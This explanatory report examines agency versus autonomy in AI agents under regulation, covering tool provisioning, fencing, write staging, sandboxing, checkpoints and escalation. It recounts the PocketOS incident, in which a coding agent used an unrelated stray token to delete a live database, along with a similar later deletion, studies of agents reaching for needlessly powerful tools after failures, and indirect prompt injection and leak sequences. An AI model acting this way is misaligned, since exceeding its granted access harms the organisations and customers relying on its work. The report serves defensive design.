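# Agency and autonomy in AI agents deployed under regulation

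## What agency and autonomy mean, and why they were confused

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out with tools in pursuit of a goal. Organisations already run agents that process documents, answer customers, search internal knowledge bases and write code. Anyone responsible for an agent needs to know its agency and its autonomy. Agency is what the agent can perceive and affect through the tools and data it has in a given deployment. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement.

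Adding a search tool widens an agent's agency, while removing an approval step raises its autonomy. An organisation can make either change without the other, yet much of the literature treated agency and autonomy as a single quantity, and some of it still does. The difference matters most under regulation, where one rule may limit agency by barring the agent from a database while another limits autonomy by reserving a decision for a human official.

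### How an agent acts

Most current agents run on large language models, which on their own only turn one text into another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent also needs an ordinary program, which they call the harness, to run the model in a loop. The model plans a step, and the harness carries it out with the tools available and returns the outcome to the model as new input. This lets the system change its plan when a step fails. They do not count software without this loop as an agent, however good its model.

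A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a search, a database write or a payment. Despite the word "call", the model never runs the function itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, and separate code performs the operation and returns the result. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a user asks about Paris, the model outputs a request for the weather tool with "Paris" as the location, the developer's program fetches the temperature, and the model uses it in a sentence. A refund, also on OpenAI's list of possible tools, works the same way, except that money has moved by the time the model receives the result.

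So people set an agent's agency and autonomy in code outside the model. They set its agency by choosing which tools go on the list, and its autonomy by choosing whether the program runs each request at once or holds it until a person approves. The deploying organisation does not always control both. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's program receives anything. The customer can leave such a tool off the list but has little chance to approve each use.

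The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post on a report by the organisation's expert group, describes AI agents as systems that act "with a degree of autonomy" and generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents under minimal supervision. All these definitions include some independence, which probably helps explain why people go from "more of an agent" to "more autonomous" without noticing.

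### What makes a setting regulated

An AI agent operates in a regulated setting when the organisation that deploys it has a legal duty to account for the agent's decisions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) takes the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its AI Act as the main examples. Safin and Balta are concerned that as an agent acts more independently, more steps separate a decision from the person who answers for it, and errors become harder to trace and to reverse before they spread.

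A public office might use an agent to sort its incoming post. Data protection law limits what the agent may read, and accountability rules require the office to keep the sorting decisions open to audit. In Safin and Balta's terms, the limit on reading constrains agency, while a rule reserving a particular decision for an official would constrain autonomy.

### Skill, reach and permission

Agency and autonomy are separate from model capability, which is how well the underlying model performs a task. Each of the three can change without the others. For example, an accounts clerk may be excellent at reconciling invoices, have a login to the payment system, and still need a manager's signature before any payment goes out. Training improves the clerk's skill but doesn't change the login or the signature rule. If the manager waives the signature, the clerk gains independence but no new skill or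 system access.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) draw on the same feature of working life in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They built a scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work, that rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy the company allows it. They rated a data engineering agent high on capability and deliberately held it to a lower level of allowed autonomy. However, the scheme has only these two ratings and counts the use of tools as part of capability, so it doesn't separate the clerk's skill from the clerk's login.

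Merging agency and autonomy hides how much a model's agency depends on its deployment, which a regulated organisation needs to know. Safin and Balta point out that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. Osmond and Jego (2026) go further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database has a good deal.

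The distinction between agency and autonomy comes mainly from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which notes that earlier work used the words interchangeably. The paper illustrates the difference with two agents. One can call only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and works through many sums unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but repeatedly stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

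Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that the developer makes, not an automatic result of a better model. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues' worked example keeps the model, tools, computer and user's request fixed and changes only the user's role, in five steps from operator to observer. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but that is enough to support a claim about what developers can build.

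Their definition of agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, is harder to apply, and they concede that "intention" has to be read loosely for software. Safin and Balta replace it with the working definition used from here on, which is what the system can perceive and affect. They include information as well as actions because a lack of data can limit an agent as much as a lack of tools. An auditor can list an agent's tools and data sources but would struggle to list its intentions.

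### Scales with a single line

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and notes that the later levels of driving automation became a basis for regulation and industry practice. Those driving levels run from a car with no automation to one that needs no driver under any conditions. A single scale suits cars fairly well because a car has the same steering and brakes at every level, and the levels differ mainly in how much of the driving a person still does. Software agents have no fixed set of controls, so two agents under identical supervision can have entirely different tools.

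*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, 2025) is a clear example of putting agency and autonomy on a single scale. It describes systems as more or less "autonomous (or agentic)" and ranks them by how much control has passed from people to the system. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's output. At the next level, the output determines which branch of the program runs, and at the level above that, it determines which function runs and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" also controls whether the program continues. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

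This scale doesn't measure whether a person approves anything the agent does. Feng and colleagues' two agents could both be placed on the multi-step rung, although one can only do arithmetic. If the many-tool agent can also write and run code, it moves to the top rung and counts as "fully autonomous", even though it is the one that keeps stopping for its user. The move to the top rung is largely a gain in what the system can affect.

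Mitchell and colleagues use the scale to argue that nobody should build agents at the top level. They gathered statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, grouped them under fourteen values, and considered how giving up human control affects each value. They find that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for assistance, efficiency and relevance, and increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. The main objection to the top level is that an agent that writes and runs its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw, and might override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit to offset these risks and prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some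 control.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by checking one warning system against another.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or offset human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even then. The disagreement depends largely on whether human involvement always improves the outcome. Feng and colleagues doubt that it does, because users who can't follow complex material may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided.

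The case against full autonomy rests on foreseeable harms, not measured ones. It also depends on two properties, a system's reach and its lack of supervision. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, but only if nobody is there to stop the payment. The argument is strong against systems that combine wide reach with little supervision, and far weaker against unsupervised systems that can do little, such as a calculator.

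*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closer to separating agency from autonomy. Its autonomy scale, taken from driving automation, has six steps, from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Autonomy is one of four properties in the paper's account. The others are the complexity of the agent's goals, the range of tasks it can handle, and "efficacy". Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, which is close to agency. The paper gives AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the same intermediate autonomy as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but scores it two steps lower on efficacy because its actions affect only the game.

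Their scales have two remaining problems when used under regulation. First, the autonomy levels describe what a system "can" do independently, which confuses the model's skill with the permission its operator gives it. Second, an agent that only observes scores zero on efficacy in every environment, even if it reads thousands of medical files, and data protection law treats such an agent very differently.

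*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility to AI systems, still follows the old usage. It states that it uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, though it recognizes that the words differ. Its experiments vary only autonomy, so within the study greater agency and greater autonomy amount to the same thing.

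Osmond and Jego object to all scales of autonomy. They call the EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" a misunderstanding, because an agent becomes autonomous through a structural change from a single run of the model to a continuing loop. They are right that a system either has such a loop or lacks one, which determines whether it is an agent. But an organisation can add or remove, one at a time, the points where the loop stops for a person, so a graded scale can still measure how often it stops.

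### Distinct but coupled

Feng and colleagues separated agency from autonomy. Safin and Balta accept the distinction and give each property its own five-level scale, but argue that in regulated work nobody can set one without considering the other. They give two reasons. When people are less involved, they can correct fewer of the agent's errors, so the agent stays reliable only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle alone. Legal and compliance rules also require human involvement as the consequences of an action grow.

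This does not contradict Feng and colleagues, whose point is about what a developer can build. A developer could give the unsupervised calculator agent a payment tool. Its autonomy would not change, but a mistaken sum could now send money to the wrong account before anyone saw it, and the organisation might breach a rule requiring a person to approve the payment.

Safin and Balta sketch how agency and autonomy constrain each other as a set of curves. They don't assume a formula or measure how tight the constraint is, and they leave empirical testing to later work. They expect the curves to move as models become more capable, because a task that needs a person's approval under a weaker model may be safe without it under a stronger one. That would relax the constraint that comes from uncorrected errors, but a legal requirement for human approval would still apply until lawmakers or regulators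 changed it.

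## Agency: what the agent can see and change

An organisation needs a way to grade an agent's agency in order to keep it within what the agent's supervision can support. Safin and Balta use five levels, and each level normally includes the abilities of those below it. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on text that a person supplies, with no tools | A person pastes in a document, the model returns a plain-language summary, and the person carries it to the next system |
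| 2 | Use safe local tools that have no contact with outside systems | A set of rules in an isolated environment flags missing fields and conflicting dates in a draft form |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | The agent searches a case-law database and returns a memo with citations |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo | The agent creates a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission |
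| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | The agent submits a completed filing, which only a formal cancellation or an appeal can reverse |

A system at agency level 1 barely qualifies as an agent, but it marks the bottom of the scale. At level 3 the system starts to take in material from outside, at level 4 it starts to change things that other people use, and at level 5 its mistakes become hard to repair. The levels only rank deployments, so level 4 does not mean twice as much agency as level 2.

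### What the agent can read

Agency includes access to data as well as tools. An agent that can submit tax filings but can't open the taxpayer's file will complete few of them.

Data access also carries risks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with an employee who has the same login. The employee opens a record and chooses what to copy elsewhere, while the agent can retrieve every record the login reaches, and all the returned text goes into the model's input. If an outsider has planted an instruction in one of those records, the model may follow it in its next call. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

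The risk is greatest when an agent can access private data, read content from untrusted sources and send information out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that inspecting any single call will miss this danger, because it comes from the combination. For example, an agent might open a customer's file, read a web page that contains a planted instruction, and then send the file's contents in an email, with each call looking normal on its own. Removing any one of the three capabilities would prevent the leak.

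The five agency levels don't capture differences in what data an agent can see well. An agent that reads published statutes and one that reads tax returns are both at level 3, so an organisation needs to record an agent's data sources as well as its level.

Agency also depends on the task. For Safin and Balta, a new tool or data source raises agency only if it lets the agent achieve more on the task it has, so a redundant tool adds nothing. That makes sense for judging what an agent can accomplish but is a poor guide to what can go wrong. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks about an appointment. The agent can answer with a tool that only reads the calendar or with one that searches the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. The second tool is redundant for this task, but using it exposes far more of the user's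 data to any error.

Yang and colleagues tested how often agents use a more powerful tool than the task needs. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and had AI models and human reviewers check that every tool could do the job alone. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even at the lower rates, anyone assessing risk should count everything the agent can reach, whether or not the task calls for it.

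### Whether an action can be undone

A reversible action is one that somebody can undo with little effort or expense before it does harm. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on how the tool works and how difficult or expensive a rollback is in practice, not on who authorised the action. For example, a manager's approval of a payment changes who answers for it but doesn't make it easier to reverse.

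Zheng and colleagues illustrate reversibility with two hypothetical agents. One commits changes to a source-code repository, which keeps earlier versions, so a developer can restore the code. The other generates and executes commands for a chemical process. If a command starts the wrong reaction, no later command restores the original materials. Requiring an engineer to approve each command makes a wrong one less likely to run, but no easier to reverse if it does.

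Their own scheme for allowing autonomy relies on the same separation. At its middle level, an agent's actions need a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the damage. This rule accepts either approval or reversibility, so it treats them as different things.

Many actions are harder to reverse than a code commit but easier to reverse than an action in a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues' data engineering agent can start jobs that fill gaps in a database. They describe these repairs as reversible but warn that an uncontrolled job can corrupt downstream systems. Undoing an action generally gets harder as more people and systems rely on its result. Another of their agents recommends equipment for oil wells but can't act on its recommendations. A wrong size can't be corrected once the equipment is down the well.

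A single task can mix several kinds of action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making agents' tool use recoverable, describes an agent that books a holiday. The airline will refund the flight, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. Safin and Balta, however, class sending an email as reversible. An organisation also can't assume that somebody has built a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems that hold them. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

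### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had no credential for that, but it found an access token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to send Railway a delete request with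 one command. The volume held the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see. The deletion took nine seconds, and the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Railway recovered the data that weekend from separate disaster backups. The restoration took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

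Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and both companies accept that it could do far more. They disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says there was no way to restrict a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

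Abdelwahab reports that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. In Safin and Balta's terms, the deletion was at agency level 4 through the website and level 5 through the API. The data and the account were the same, so the difference in level came entirely from the tool.

The agent was nominally working on a test system, but a forgotten file gave it agency level 5 over live data. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies listed "privilege escalation", where a system gains more access than it should have, among the risks of agents. The problem persists with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed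 it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Giving and revoking tools

Safin and Balta describe three controls on agency. The most direct is tool provisioning, which means deciding which tools the agent gets and which credentials each tool uses. The agent can't take an action for which it has no tool. If the developer removes the only tool that writes to a database, an agent at agency level 4 or 5 drops to level 3.

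Withholding a tool prevents the agent from doing work that needs it, so somebody has to predict what the work will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on controlling agents' access, observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, so developers are tempted to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Some recent systems instead narrow the set at each step of the task. The paper recommends judging such systems by more than the attacks they stop, since they can also refuse legitimate calls, burden users and slow the work down.

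*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study of what happens when models write an agent's list of permissions. Leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't use. Making the models stricter overall would reduce the second error and worsen the first.

Provisioning fails when the agent can do things that its tool list doesn't include. Millstone and colleagues warn that hiding a tool from the model is not enough if the tool will still run when called. At PocketOS, nobody had given the agent a tool for deleting volumes, but it put one together from a command line and a stray token.

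### Tool fencing

Some tools are necessary but can do more than the task requires. A caseworker's agent, for example, may need to update case files, but not every file or field. Provisioning determines which tools the agent can request, and tool fencing checks the arguments, the inputs the model fills in for each request.

The tool's own code compares the arguments of each request with a permitted range and rejects any call that falls outside it before it has any effect. Safin and Balta distinguish fencing by target from fencing by value. A search tool that can open only one collection of documents is fenced by target. A tool that refuses any update containing a field reserved for human entry is fenced by value, as would be a payment tool that rejects any sum over €100.

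Fencing keeps the useful part of a tool, so the agent usually loses less than it would if the tool were removed. But somebody has to write the rules and update them when the tool changes. Rules about what a tool may send back to the agent also need a description of the tool's output, which is often missing. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers had one.

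Permission checks can also allow every call in a harmful sequence. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads the logs, which happen to contain a secret access key, then writes a summary and posts it to the team's chat. Reading logs, summarising them and notifying the team are all permitted. The harm comes from the secret passing from the logs to the summary to the chat, which a check on one call at a time can't detect.

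### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

A developer could tell the agent what not to do instead of enforcing the limit in code. The model then has to interpret that instruction along with the user's request and whatever the tools return, so a planted instruction or an unexpected error can change what it does. A fence runs in separate code and checks only the call the model requests, so it blocks a forbidden call however the model arrived at it.

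PocketOS's written rules told the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the limits built into the tokens and the interfaces that carry out deletions. The case supports this conclusion slightly less clearly than it seems to, because the rule, as the agent later quoted it, referred to commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, and the deletion was a request to a hosting company. A technical limit that covered only git commands would have missed it too. Crane also publishes a "confession" in which the agent listed the principles it had violated. The agent produced this text afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

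Experiments provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues added a security notice to the prompt, telling models to prefer narrow tools, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The notice reduced needless use of powerful tools, but it helped less once the narrow tools had failed a few times. Failures had a strong effect even without the notice. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also looked for a stronger credential after it hit an obstacle.

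Training against the use of needlessly powerful tools worked better than the notice, but Qwen3-8B still used them in 27% of scenarios. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to refuse most harmful requests, but its needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Millstone and colleagues compared prompt rules with outside enforcement. They built imitations of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow, and gave 71 tasks in them to agents running on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some agents received a prompt with six rules on handling data. Others received the same prompt, but their calls also passed through a separate program, which checked each request and removed forbidden records and fields from each reply. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden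 change went through.

| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent fulfilled the request | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

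The prompt mostly changed what the agents wrote at the end. By then, many of them had already read the protected data or made the forbidden change. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages had the same weakness, because it saw them only after the tools had run. In tests on one of the four models, agents with this reviewer still failed in 58.6% of trials.

Part of the fall in fulfilled requests is deliberate. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to refuse the request or hold it for a decision, and the graders counted those as unfulfilled. The share of trials with work that was both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. However, only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the program would obstruct legitimate work in an ordinary office.

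The authors work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of the program, and they chose tasks where the policy would apply. The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use, and newer models may follow prompts more faithfully. But even a faithful model must read a prompt rule, and often the record it covers, before it can apply the rule, while enforcement outside the model can keep the record from reaching it.

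Enforcement in code can still fail if the code or its rules are flawed. In two of the trials with outside enforcement, an agent worked out a protected value from information that the rules allowed it to see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, found many that enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement, but none with a proof that the enforcement is correct.

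### Write staging

Some tasks end in a final write, such as a court filing or a change to a land register. The agent can't complete them without the write tool, and a fence can't block a wrong filing that uses permitted values. Write staging splits the action in two. The agent proposes a change, and the system stores it as a draft, apart from the authoritative record that others rely on. A separate step then commits the draft to the record. If the draft is wrong, someone can discard it before the record changes.

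Safin and Balta describe staging as lowering an action from agency level 5 to level 4 until it is committed. They class it as a control on agency because it changes the action without specifying who commits it, which could be a person at a checkpoint or a program once certain conditions hold. Some systems of record already accept drafts. For the others, the organisation must build its own holding layer, which slows the process.

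Mohammadi and colleagues show how staging can work across many tools. Their software wraps each tool in a small adapter that records what kind of effect the tool has. In the holiday example, the reservations go through immediately, and the software cancels them if a later step fails. The adapter holds back the confirmation email, reports it to the agent as queued, and sends it only after the rest of the booking succeeds.

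They tested this with 500 emails that should not be sent, for instance because an earlier step had failed. Their software sent none of them. A system that relied on cancelling steps afterwards sent 400, since cancellation can't recall an email, and a system with no protection sent all 500. In a parallel test, every system delivered all 500 valid emails, so holding messages back did not block legitimate ones.

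The protection depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. The system also can't control a call that doesn't pass through an adapter. Even with correct labels, if a task ends in two payments to different banks and the second fails after the first has gone through, the software can report the half-finished result but can't recall the money. The software checks only that the task has reached a point where the payment may go out, so a separate check has to establish that the amount and the recipient are correct.

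Staging a whole task also helps stop harmful sequences that fencing misses. Chen and colleagues keep an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox until the task is complete. Their system tracks which earlier results each new one came from, so it can detect that a chat message derives from a log containing a secret. They ran 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Staging the whole task stopped all 45, while defences modelled on existing ones, many of which check each call separately, stopped 14 before any damage.

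Tasks also ran about a quarter faster than without the system, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval. Where a person must review each commit, the wait could easily be longer than the time saved.

### The command line problem

Many agents, especially those that write code, have a command line, a single tool that accepts typed commands and can start almost any program on the computer. With it an agent can read files, delete them or send requests across the internet. The PocketOS agent needed only a command line and a token to delete a database. An agent with a command line arguably belongs to all five levels at once, which would make the scale meaningless for some of the most widely used agents.

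Safin and Balta grade agency by what the agent can perceive and affect in a particular deployment. The same command line can therefore have different agency levels, depending on where it runs and which credentials are within its reach. Suppose it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a copy of some files, no network connection and no passwords. The agent can type any command, but the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Safin and Balta place code in a sandbox at level 2. A connection that can only read outside sources raises the agent to level 3, and a credential for editing drafts raises it to level 4. A token that can delete a live database raises it to level 5, even if nobody meant the agent to use the token.

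A sandbox uses operating system limits to restrict which files a program can open and which connections it can make. The drawback is that the agent's work also stays inside. Chen and colleagues note that isolation protects the computer but doesn't determine which results should leave the sandbox. Finished code eventually has to reach a live system, so releasing it needs a separate control, and staging is an obvious choice. A sandbox is also software, and a flaw in it can let the agent out.

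Narrow credentials let the server enforce the limit. If the token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, Railway's server would have refused the agent's delete request. Since the incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. It also recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens, which are never stored in a file, and limits them to the projects the customer selects. Narrow credentials take more work, because someone has to create and track more of them. Abdelwahab attributes the over-broad token to "the path of least resistance".

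These replies successfully defend the scale, but they make it harder to apply. An auditor can judge the agency level of an agent with a few specific tools largely from the list of tools and the limits on each. If the agent has a command line, the auditor has to search the whole environment for connections and credentials, and one overlooked file can move the agent from agency level 2 to level 5. An organisation that must account for what its agent can reach is therefore better off giving the agent specific tools for live systems and keeping the command line inside a sandbox.

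## Autonomy: when a person is involved

Tool fencing and write staging limit what an agent's actions can do, but whether anyone looks at an action before it takes effect depends on the agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by which of five roles the agent's user has. Safin and Balta, whose examples appear in the table, adapt these roles to regulated work.

| Autonomy level | Person's role | Division of work | Example in a public office |
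|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person gives each command and the agent does one piece of work | An official asks about a policy, and the agent finds and summarises the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | The person and the agent share the work and pass it back and forth | The agent drafts a permit assessment, and the official edits sections and assigns checks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the planning and asks the person for direction | The agent outlines a regulatory review and asks which statutes come first |
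| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but waits for approval before consequential actions | The agent prepares a case file and waits for sign-off before writing to the record |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works without waiting, and the person monitors it | Compliance checks run from start to finish, and a supervisor reviews flagged exceptions |

### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues use the same request to illustrate all five levels. A user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level the agent can operate programs on the user's computer, browse the web, run code and write documents.

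At autonomy level 1, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. It takes no action that the user hasn't requested or accepted.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might handle the hypotheses and the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its work.

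At level 3, the agent plans and does nearly everything, and the user may no longer be able to edit its work directly. The user can still pause it and send comments, for example telling it to delay the quantitative analysis until they have reviewed the research questions. The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable.

At level 4, the agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It stops when it needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that the user listed beforehand as needing approval. Before writing a report, it proposes an informal document in bullet points and waits for the user to approve. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log but can control it only with an emergency off switch.

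A regulated organisation would find that last restriction hard to defend. Safin and Balta relax it so that a supervisor can still intervene at autonomy level 5. The rest of this report uses their version, in which no action at level 5 waits for a person, although somebody may be watching.

Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that waits for a second agent's approval would be at autonomy level 4 even with no person involved. Under a rule that requires a human decision, that agent would count as unsupervised, so it belongs at level 5 on a scale of human involvement.

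A higher autonomy level isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, where a mistake has serious consequences and someone must be accountable for it, and level 4 for work with many small decisions. They leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by listing those actions itself, as the user in the example does.

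### Different levels within one workflow

An autonomy level describes a single step, and a workflow usually has several steps. Safin and Balta give the example of a tool that matches citizens' projects with public funding programmes. Before anyone applies, an agent translates each programme's eligibility criteria into rules a computer can run and writes them to a database. Nobody signs off the individual rules, so this step is at autonomy level 5. When an applicant describes a project, the system extracts a profile with the amount, location and type of project. The applicant must check the profile before the search begins, so this step is at level 4. The system then decides clear cases on its own and leaves unclear ones to the applicant.

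Mistakes in the two steps have different effects. An error in an applicant's profile affects one search, and the applicant can correct it. An error in a rule could mislead every applicant it applies to, and an applicant who sees only a profile would have little reason to suspect it. Giving the whole tool a single autonomy level would hide the fact that nobody reviews the step where a mistake could affect more applicants.

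### Checkpoints, escalation and delegation

A checkpoint pauses the agent at the same step every time, however good its output looks, so that a person can approve, reject or correct the work. Because the pause is part of the workflow, an auditor can tell where a person was supposed to step in. The drawback is that somebody has to review every item.

Safin and Balta's other example is a public organisation that uses agents to sort incoming letters, emails and receipts. The system chooses the responsible unit, writes a summary and emails the item to that unit. At first, an expert had to confirm each item at a checkpoint before it went out. As the classification software became more accurate, the organisation dropped the checkpoint. Safin and Balta report that the expected number of misdirected items had fallen below the threshold that justified reviewing every item, but they don't give the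 error rate or the threshold.

The organisation replaced the checkpoint with escalation, in which the system itself pauses when it is uncertain about a case. If the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, the item goes to an expert and is handled at autonomy level 4. Every other item goes out at level 5. An agent can also escalate because its documents contradict each other or a case lies outside its remit. Escalation suits work in which most cases are easy and nobody can say in advance which will be hard. But if the system escalates too often or too vaguely, people stop trusting it.

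Delegation raises autonomy because one agent hands another agent work that a person would otherwise have done. In the sorting system, one sub-agent summarises each item, and another combines the summary with the classifier's output to write a justification for the proposed unit. If a letter goes to the wrong place, the fault may lie in the summary, the classifier or a persuasive justification that an expert accepted. Safin and Balta warn that such errors are harder to attribute than a human decision, so the organisation needs records of each handover and limits on each sub-agent's task. The justification is also a weaker safeguard than it might seem, because the sub-agent writes it to support an answer that already exists.

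### A worked example of escalation

Suppose the sorting system handles 10,000 items and chooses the wrong unit for 300 of them. It sends the 1,000 items with the lowest confidence to an expert, and these contain 180 of the errors. The other 120 errors are among the 9,000 items that it sends automatically.

The confidence score is useful here because the 1,000 escalated items contain 180 errors, while a random batch of 1,000 would contain about 30. The expert sees 60% of the errors while reviewing only 10% of the items. However, even if the expert corrects all 180, which is optimistic, the other 120 remain. The expert would find some of these by reviewing more items, but only about one in 75 of the items not escalated is wrong.

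Those 120 errors pass because the threshold is applied only to the system's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, a letter about a tax matter might use the housing department's vocabulary. If the classifier assigns it to housing with high confidence, it passes the threshold just as a correctly sorted letter would.

Escalation can rely on two properties of a confidence score. The example needs only good ranking, meaning that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. An organisation that lets an agent act whenever it is "95% sure" also needs good calibration, meaning that answers scored at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

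### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Many agents run on language models that state their confidence as a number when asked. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which is a problem for escalation because hard cases most need a person.

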